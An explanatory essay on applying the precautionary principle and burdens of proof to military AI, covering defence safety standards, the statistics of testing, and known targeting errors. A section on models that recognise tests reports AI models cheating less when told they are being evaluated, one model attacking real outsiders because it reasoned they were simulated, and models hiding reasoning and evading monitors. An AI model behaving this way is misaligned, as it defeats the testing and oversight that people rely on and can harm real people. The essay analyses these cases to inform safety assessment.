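# The precautionary principle and military AI: who should have to prove that a system is safe?

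## What is the precautionary principle, and what is a burden of proof?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with serious harm before science has settled how likely the harm is. Under all of them, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action. Governments first wrote such rules against air pollution and later extended them to chemicals, food and the climate. Some lawyers now apply the principle to artificial intelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it obliges states to guard against human extinction by AI, although nobody can say how probable that is.

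Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. Suppose a defence ministry wants to field a system and nobody knows how safe it is. Does the ministry have to show that the system is safe, or do its critics have to show that it is dangerous? Lawyers call this a question about the burden of proof.

### From German clean-air law to Rio and Wingspread

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*; *Vorsorge* means roughly "care taken in advance". Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the term to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s and dates its arrival in English-language documents to 1982. Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, recounts that the German government's first environmental programme, of 1971, already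 contained the main idea that policy should prevent damage through planning instead of reacting afterwards. Air pollution was killing forests at the time, which helped the idea gain support. The federal government declared precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy in 1976 and again in 1986.

German law already had a duty to prevent foreseeable dangers before it adopted the precautionary principle. According to the German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle* (2021), that duty applies when someone can foresee damage with a reasonable degree of probability. The precautionary principle applies earlier, while knowledge of the damage, its probability or its causes is still incomplete. The argument for acting earlier rested largely on past cases. Bobbert gives the example of asbestos, where the first clear and credible warnings date from 1898 but governments took precautions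 only about half a century later, and then gradually.

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". They are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

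Six years later, a private meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, went further. Thirty-two scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on a statement that appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). When an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, they wrote, "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. They placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They also wanted the process of applying the principle to be open and democratic, to include the people the activity might affect, and to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

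The two texts differ, although they are often cited together as if they were interchangeable. Principle 15 removes one excuse for delay, but a government that accepts it may still decline to act because the measure costs too much, or because the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible. The Wingspread statement calls for action without these conditions on cost and severity. It also specifies who has to prove what, which Principle 15 does not. However, the Wingspread statement represents only the people who attended the meeting, while Principle 15 was agreed by governments.

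Neither text deals with weapons. The stated purpose of Principle 15 is to protect the environment. The United Nations declaration covers war separately in Principle 24, which calls on states to respect the law that protects the environment during armed conflict and does not mention uncertainty. The Wingspread participants did call for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors" and named government entities among those who should adopt it, so their statement could be read to cover a weapons programme. Still, anyone who applies the precautionary principle to military AI is extending it and has to justify doing so.

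Writers usually sort versions of the principle by strength. Weak versions permit protective action under uncertainty, while strong versions require it, or bar an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The Rio Declaration is the standard example of the weak kind, and the Wingspread Statement is closer to the strong. Official usage mixes the two. Bobbert quotes a European Commission summary in which the principle "allows or requires" protective measures, and a European Parliament overview in which a potentially harmful action should not go ahead until further evidence is available. Critics find the weak version trivial and the strong one incoherent, because precautions carry dangers of their own.

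### Harm, evidence and response

Any version of the precautionary principle has three parts, which Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* calls a "tripod": a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. A version that leaves one of them blank gives no guidance. The economist Alan Randall puts the same structure into a template, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces: when a threat is graver than level T, and the evidence for it is better than level E, the response should be stronger than level R. To use the template, somebody has to choose T, E and R.

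For software that recommends targets to a human commander, the threat might be any civilian death caused by a mistaken recommendation, only a pattern of such deaths, or only an error that could widen the war. The evidence could be a record of actual failures, or much less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik requires only that a threat be plausible, and he counts analogy and precedent among the grounds for plausibility. A new system with no combat record may offer only grounds of that kind. The response can vary the most. The Umweltbundesamt lists responses ranging from gathering information to outright bans. For the targeting software, the equivalents would range from another round of trials, through limits on where commanders may use it, to a refusal to field it.

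Two people can therefore both endorse "the precautionary principle for military AI" when one wants better testing and the other wants a treaty. Even the seemingly definite Wingspread wording leaves much of this open. Turner and Hartzell complain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that it doesn't specify what counts as a threat of harm or who must pay for the precaution.

### Risk and uncertainty

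The evidence condition rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight made famous. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Decision theorists now say that people decide under risk when they know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, and under uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only vague ones. A worse condition is ignorance, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes.

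An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a mistaken strike kills 20 people and the system makes such a mistake once in 1,000 uses. The expected toll is 0.02 deaths per use, which a ministry can compare with the toll from the same strikes without the system. Now suppose the testers know only that the error rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 50. The expected toll is then between 0.002 and 0.4 deaths per use, and the ministry may be unable to tell whether the toll would be higher with the system or without it.

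The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that fair dice and coins are close to the only clear cases of known probabilities, so almost all real decisions are decisions under uncertainty. When people treat a decision as one under risk, they have chosen to simplify it. That seems right, and it makes the distinction a matter of how much the simplification distorts the decision. For a component that engineers have tested thousands of times in the conditions of its use, the distortion is probably very small. The word "risk" can also mislead, because safety engineers often use it for the expected amount of harm, such as the statistically expected number of deaths from an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this sense to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.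 An estimate of "low risk" in this sense is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

### The parts of a burden of proof

Courts have long had rules for deciding cases that the evidence does not settle. The New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof?* uses a definition from *Black's Law Dictionary* that covers both a party's duty to prove a disputed claim and which side loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too difficult to find. In a dispute about a weapon's safety, it helps to ask three questions separately.

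A court in a civil case relies on the parties to produce the evidence. Hay and Spier explain in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that the function of the burden of proof is to divide that work between them. A minister who has to approve a new system is in much the same position as the court, because ministers do not test systems themselves.

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the ministry's engineers must prove that a system is safe and their trials settle nothing, the system stays in storage. If critics must prove that it is unsafe, the same system is deployed after the same trials.

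The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. A New York judge had found it more likely than not that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, but conceded that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The boy faced up to six years' confinement on that finding. The Supreme Court held that the case required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In a concurring opinion, Justice Harlan described a standard of proof as an instruction about how confident the person judging the facts should be.

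The burden of proof can be split between parties. In German environmental law, according to the Umweltbundesamt, the state may act once there are plausible or serious indications of a danger, even if it is not convinced that the danger is real. The firm that causes the concern must then refute those indications. Somebody other than the firm has to raise a reasoned worry first, so the firm does not have to answer every conceivable fear.

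According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proponent who bears the burden of proof has to show that a technology is safe up to some threshold, so the common objection that no one can prove absolute safety misreads the requirement. Critics under the opposite rule would likewise have to show danger up to some threshold, and the hard part is choosing the threshold. The same article reports an argument from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that where the burden falls also affects how much evidence is produced. A company has a motive to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to find out if the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise.

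### Two ways to be wrong

A ministry can make two mistakes about a new system. It can field an unsafe one or withhold a safe one. Statisticians call such errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether the test is for danger or for safety, so the plain descriptions are clearer.

In a hypothetical example, a ministry tests 100 candidate systems, of which 50 are safe and 50 are unsafe. Testing correctly identifies 30 of the safe systems and 30 of the unsafe ones. The results for the other 40 are inconclusive, and half of those systems are safe. If the proponent carries the burden of proof, the ministry keeps all 40 out of service, including 20 safe systems. If the critics carry it, the ministry fields all 40, including 20 unsafe ones. Leaving the burden unassigned does not help, because the ministry must still either use each of the 40 systems or not. Better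 testing would reduce both mistakes by shrinking the inconclusive group.

The standard of proof works in the same way. Harlan noted in the U.S. Supreme Court case that a lower standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones. He concluded that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each error is. Decision theory gives a way to calculate the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *U* the harm from fielding it if it is unsafe, and *W* the harm from withholding it if it is safe. Fielding has the lower expected harm when *pU* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, or when *p* is less than *W*/(*U* + *W*). If fielding an unsafe system is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, the ministry should go ahead only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that the system is safe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls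 to 50 per cent.

The formula needs a value for *p*, and under uncertainty nobody has a good one. Even so, the worse it is to field an unsafe system, relative to withholding a safe one, the more evidence a ministry should want first. Engineers cannot work out the ratio of *U* to *W* from test data. Steel makes a similar point about environmental science, where what people accept as sufficient evidence of safety reflects a value judgement about how bad needless regulation and harm would each be. Ordinary research habits can hide that judgement. Scientists usually assume there is no effect until they see strong evidence of one, which is a sensible way to keep false claims out of textbooks. An official who takes the same approach, and asks whether anyone has proved a system dangerous, has put the burden of proof on the critics, perhaps without noticing.

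### AI in defence

Mistakes do much more harm in some military uses of AI than in others. In logistics, AI forecasts which parts will fail and plans transport. Intelligence analysts use it to search satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages. Decision-support systems analyse information and recommend targets or actions to a human who decides. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In cyber operations, AI helps to find software flaws, either to repair or to exploit them. In nuclear command, it could search early-warning data for signs of an attack, where a false alarm might start a war. A bad forecast about spare parts does little harm and can soon be corrected, so hardly any version of the precautionary principle would apply to it. The debate is mainly about uses in which errors can kill people or cannot be undone.

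The principle comes from environmental policy and is harder to apply to those uses, partly because they involve an opponent. Unlike a river protected by pollution rules, an enemy will look for inputs that make a system fail, so the failure rate depends partly on someone who wants it to be high. The enemy may also be building similar systems, which increases the potential harm from withholding one's own.

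A second difficulty is secrecy. The Wingspread participants wanted an open process, but for a weapon, that would reveal its weaknesses to the other side. Armed forces therefore have good reason to keep test results secret, which leaves the party proposing the system with nearly all the evidence about it.

The Science and Environmental Health Network explained the shifted burden as a duty on those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". No one could do that for a missile, because weapons are supposed to do harm. For military AI, "safe" has to mean something narrower, for example that the system does not strike civilians or friendly troops by mistake and does not set off an escalation that no one ordered. The law of war already includes a duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians, known as precautions in attack, which is separate from the precautionary principle despite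 the similar name.

Finally, the people at risk are often foreigners. The United Nations declaration assumes that people threatened by pollution have some standing. Principle 10 gives citizens access to information and to the courts, and under Principle 19 states are to warn their neighbours before activities that may do serious environmental damage across a border. Civilians living where a foreign army is fighting have no vote on that army's weapons and little prospect of a hearing in its courts, and no army will notify them before it tries out a new targeting system. If the burden of proof lies with those who object, these civilians would have to prove the danger from records that the foreign army keeps secret.

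## Why do the usual methods of assessing risk struggle with military AI?

An army might be unable to say how often a new AI system makes fatal mistakes, even if it opened all its records. Defence engineers have an established procedure for estimating such risks, but it suits hardware, whose failures they can count. It produces much weaker estimates for software that learned its behaviour from examples.

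In the United States the procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires designers of those weapons to follow it. The 2012 edition is still in force. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the department had amended the standard in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. They also reported that a working group had listed 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow if the department approved one. The Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing edition E in a safety supplement of May 2026.

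### Severity, probability and control

An engineer who follows the 2012 text starts by listing hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. For each hazard, she grades how bad the accident could be and how likely it is. The top grade of severity, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill or totally and permanently disable someone, do significant irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two grades together give a level of risk.

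| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The engineers then reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must formally accept the remaining risk. For "serious" and "high" risks, a representative of the system's users must agree first.

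The first difficulty with learned systems is listing their hazards. Engineers draw up the list partly from accident records and experience with similar older systems. A brake fails in a fairly small number of ways, most of them already known, but an image recogniser can fail on some combination of vehicle, camouflage, light, weather and camera angle, and nobody can say in advance which combinations matter. Any hazard that no one has thought of is left out of the analysis, so it is never rated.

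The severity scale has a different weakness, which isn't specific to AI. Its highest category, "catastrophic", begins at one death, so it includes a mistaken strike on one farmer, a mistaken strike on a full school bus and a false alarm that starts a war. The matrix therefore can't distinguish the ordinary dangers of military equipment from the ones that lead people to invoke the precautionary principle.

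The standard mostly does without a probability of software failure, because the figure for a single software function is hard to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead sort software into five categories by how much control it has. The categories range from autonomous software, whose faults nobody can detect and stop in time, to software with no effect on safety. In the middle categories, independent safeguards or a human operator can prevent a fault from causing an accident. The category and the severity of the possible accident together fix a "level of rigor", which is the amount of checking the software needs. For autonomous software that could kill, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they leave some of this undone, the programme manager records the risk as high. The manager then either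 pays for the missing work or asks the responsible official to accept the risk, so missing evidence does not by itself keep the system out of service.

Analysing the code and requirements makes sense for conventional software, because a programmer wrote each rule and another programmer can read it. A learned system also contains ordinary code, but its behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights, often many millions of them, that developers set by training. An engineer can't tell from reading the weights whether the system mistakes buses for tanks. Analysing the requirements doesn't help much either, because nobody can write down a complete rule for what a tank looks like, which is why the developers trained a model. An engineer could complete all of these analyses and still know almost nothing about that kind of error, so most of the useful evidence has to come from testing.

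The categories of control are also hard to apply to decision-support systems. Software that recommends targets would probably fall into the third category if the commander who reviews the recommendations counts as an independent safeguard, and into a stricter one if not. In the third category, even software that could kill is exempt from code analysis. But whether a commander is a real safeguard depends on how people behave when they are tired and hurried, which engineers can't determine by inspecting the software. If commanders approve nearly everything, the engineers have rated a system that is autonomous in practice as supervised, and have checked it less as a result.

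### What clean trials can show

Testing can set an upper limit on a failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* at each use, and engineers run *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, engineers set the limit at the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent, so they solve (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound.

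After a thousand clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, or about 30 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out one that high. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Reaching "improbable" takes about three million, if one in a million is read as a rate per use. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 trials.

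No ministry will fire 30,000 missiles to test one type. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper on the ethics of developing these weapons, recommends using data from actual conditions when the risks of deployment are especially high. That advice is reasonable, but collecting enough data would again require an impractical number of tests. The paper describes the range of scenarios that testers would have to cover as "immense, if not infinite".

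An overall failure rate can also hide the failure that matters most. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If testers showed this drone 10,000 vehicles, including ten school buses, they would expect it to misidentify one bus, and about a third of the time it would misidentify none. To put a ceiling of 1 per cent on the error rate for buses, they would need to test about 300 buses without an error. They would then have to repeat the test for ambulances, tractors and every other kind of vehicle people drive in a war zone.

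Trumbull suggests that commanders could fly the drone at night, when school buses are empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. Those are good precautions, but they depend on knowing about the fault, which was found in his example because someone thought to include school buses in the tests.

### How use differs from the trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand video frames from ten flights over one valley look like a thousand trials, but if the frames from each flight mostly succeed or fail together, they count as closer to ten. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate.

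The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. When the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing, engineers call this distribution shift. Trumbull's drone could face a mild case. Buses were one vehicle in 1,000 in the invented test. If the army sends the same drone to a suburb where they are one in 20, it will mistake about 50 buses for armoured vehicles among every 10,000 vehicles it inspects, where the test mix led the engineers to expect one. Engineers who know the error rate for buses and the new mix of traffic can at least recalculate the expected number of mistakes. They can't do that for things absent from the trials, such as smoke from a burning refinery or a type of civilian truck that nobody photographed. *Just preparation for war* describes current systems as brittle, meaning that they work poorly outside the circumstances their makers planned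 for, and adds that operators may find it hard to tell when that has happened.

An enemy looks for faults that testing has missed. Suppose a recogniser fails on one paint pattern in 100,000. Even 30,000 trials with random patterns would miss the fault about three times in four. An enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every vehicle he owns, and the recogniser will fail on all of them. The testers' bound on the failure rate was correct only for patterns chosen at random. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count such attacks among the hazards of autonomous weapons, along with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a system learns from. A poisoned system could pass every trial if nobody but the attacker knows what triggers the fault.

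Test results also go out of date. If developers release a new version every month and each version needs 30,000 clean trials, testers must run 360,000 trials a year. Retesting only the part that changed, as they might after replacing a bolt, is risky with a learned model, because retraining to fix one error can alter behaviour elsewhere. In a 2024 webinar, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications*, the Pentagon's information centre on defence systems (DSIAC) listed continuous software deployment and the rapid adoption of AI among the pressures on safety certification, whose objectives "have not changed". A weapon that keeps learning in the field, a possibility Trumbull also raises, may soon differ from the version that was tested.

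Copies of one model can all fail at once. If 1,000 drones each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, about one drone will fail each day and hardly ever more than five. If the drones all run the same model and fail only in a kind of haze that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but every drone fails on the day of the haze. An engineer who rates the drones one at a time gives the same probability grade in both cases. The shared fault also undermines redundancy, a common remedy, because a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. Under the Department of Defense standard, engineers may give credit for redundant safeguards only if the safeguards are independent.

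The people who use a system can also change after it has been tested. Suppose a targeting system makes one bad recommendation in 100 and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those, so one in 1,000 gets through. After some months of good recommendations, the reviewer relaxes and catches only one in ten. Now nine in 1,000 get through, although the software performs exactly as it did in the trials. Blanchard and colleagues list over-reliance among the weaknesses of soldiers who work with autonomous weapons, and *Just preparation for war* calls for "calibrated" trust, meaning reliance that fits how predictably the system performs in a given context. Testing operators and software together would catch some of this, but probably not all, because people in a trial know they are being watched and have not had months to get used to the system.

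### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose AI model might work better because it is being tested, a practical concern that engineers have not had with fuses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests such models before their release. It is especially interested in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

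A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that evaluators were reading that text.

A model can ask whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, so the 96 per cent does not show that the results were misleading. There is less evidence on whether awareness of a test changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Judges with access to the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus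 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

One small experiment did measure a difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7 per cent. For the preceding version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 per cent against 53). The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is still uncomfortable because the only change was a sentence that told the model about the test.

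Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a security incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real outsiders during an AISI evaluation. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A military planning system with the same tendency could treat a live operation as an exercise.

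Running more trials reduces random error, but it does not correct for a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test. Every trial of such a model carries the same bias, so the upper bound on its failure rate describes only its behaviour under test. Suppose the true failure rate in use were five times the rate in trials, roughly the ratio in peralice's experiment. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would then support an upper bound of one in 2,000, not the one in 10,000 that the formula gives. The factor of five is only an illustration, because nobody has published such a ratio for a defence system, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal it.

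These findings matter where a ministry builds planning, cyber or decision-support tools on general-purpose models, but they do not apply to every military use of AI. A small model that labels vehicles in a video feed, for example, has probably never learned anything about evaluations, and its main problem is distribution shift.

If trials can't settle whether a system is safe, a ministry might field it anyway and monitor it closely. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. That reasoning is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better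 at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and in simulated tests they more often evaded monitors that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Its tests did not involve weapons, but monitoring has been getting weaker as a way to make up for inadequate trials.

### Rating the knowledge behind a rating

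In the American matrix, a "remote" probability looks the same whether it comes from 50 trials or 50,000. Blanchard and colleagues want to show the difference, using a framework that borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The framework starts by splitting a risk into four parts. For Trumbull's drone, the hazard would include its recognition errors and the size of its warhead. Exposure is who and what is within reach. Vulnerability covers whatever makes those people easier to hurt, such as being too poor to leave. The response is the set of safeguards, such as a remote off switch or a limit on where the drone may fly. This improves on rating the weapon alone, because the same drone gets different ratings in an empty desert and in a town.

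The framework then rates the risk using a matrix with five grades of severity and five bands of likelihood, each band covering a fifth of the scale from impossible to certain. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as an illustration, and it is of little use until somebody specifies the period that the likelihood covers. An event of "major" severity in the lowest band, from 0 to 0.20, counts as a low risk. If the likelihood is the chance of failure at each use, a weapon that hits the wrong target once in six attempts would fall in that band. If it is the chance of at least one failure during a campaign, the rating depends on the number of uses. With a failure rate of one in 10,000 per use, that chance is about 10 per cent over 1,000 uses and 63 per cent over 10,000, which raises the rating for a major harm from "low" to "extreme".

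The next step, which comes from the risk scholar Terje Aven, is new for autonomous weapons. Assessors grade the background knowledge behind each likelihood as strong, medium or weak. They consider how much relevant data there is, whether the assumptions are sound, how well anyone understands the system, whether experts agree and whether the analysis allows for surprises. They give a risk more weight when the knowledge behind it is weak. In the paper's example, mistaken targeting is in the lowest likelihood band, but that estimate is based on weak knowledge. An enemy's attack on the system's software is one band higher, based on strong knowledge, so the two risks could get the same rating.

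In the row for major harm, moving up one band turns a "low" risk into a "high" one, so ignorance counts against the system and gives its developers a reason to pay for more tests. If the assessors of Trumbull's drone had seen only ten school buses, they would have to call their knowledge of bus errors weak, even if the drone had made no errors on those ten. With an ordinary matrix, they could rate such errors "improbable" without accounting for how few buses they had seen.

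But the method gives no reason why weak knowledge should move a rating by one band rather than by more or less. If an enemy finds a paint pattern that makes the system fail, the true failure rate may be thousands of times the tested one, while in a milder case the tests may have been about right. Grading the strength of knowledge is also a judgement. Blanchard and colleagues worry that different regulators, or one regulator in different years, could rate the same weapon differently, and they include background knowledge partly to make ratings more consistent. This does make assessors show their reasons, but they may still disagree about what "weak" means, and experts who agree may share a mistake.

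Part of the correction, the allowance for small samples, needs no such judgement. Engineers could enter the upper bound on the failure rate instead of their best guess. Thirty trials without a failure would then count as a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, and 30,000 as up to 0.01 per cent. The grade for background knowledge would then only have to reflect how closely the trials resembled war, but assessors lack the data to judge that. For a new weapon facing a new enemy, honest assessors would probably have to write "weak" beside almost every hazard. All the ratings would then rise together, and the ministry would still have to decide how cautious to be when knowledge is weak.

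## What do known errors show about the danger?

An assessor who knows little about a new weapon can still look at how similar systems have failed. Past accidents are the most direct evidence that a threat is credible. The record for military AI is short. It starts with air defences that contained no machine learning, and in most of the recent cases the armed force involved disputes the main facts or keeps them secret.

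### Air defences in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis can fire without a human order, but that day the captain gave one, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty attributed this largely to stress and to sailors fitting the data to the attack they expected.

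Aegis would have passed a test of its radar tracking, so requiring stricter proof of safety would have helped only if the proof had covered the crew as well. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so sailors had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the plane was climbing. Trials with a crew under pressure might have exposed that weakness, and Fogarty later recommended work on the displays.

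The errors of American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq began in the software. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to give its crew a fuller picture of the airspace. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

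A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. In the war, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, so Patriot would have passed a test that only required an average of no more than one wrongful shootdown per 10,000 flights. A test of its known weak points might have kept it out of the war. According to the task force, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The army had this evidence before it deployed the batteries.

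### Target recognition in Syria, target lists in Gaza

Machine learning entered American targeting through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to find people and vehicles in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Three men were in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The American military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

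If that account is right, the software made no error. It correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test would have counted this as a success. The commander lacked evidence that the people inside were a threat, and no test of a vehicle detector could have provided that evidence.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published allegations by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had approved its lists, they said, after analysts checked several hundred names and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

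The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) attributes the admission of poor vetting to the army, but the unnamed officers made it, and the army rejected it. No public inquiry has settled the matter.

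The officers' account is unusual because it includes a test result. If one in ten names on the list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. If a check of 300 names found 30 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. Nobody has published how many of the people listed by mistake were attacked by the army. The error rate also covers only mistakes about a target's links to Hamas, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in the same strikes. A demand for more testing would have changed little, and only a stricter error threshold would have stopped the system, because on the officers' account the army knew the error rate and accepted it.

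### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182. In July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no complete list of the dead.

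Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from unnamed officials, who describe an old database error. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. American targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. A letter from Senator Kaine's office cites press reports that an analyst questioned this as early as 2019, yet officials kept revalidating the target. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Within a week, the first stages of the military's own damage assessment pointed to American responsibility.

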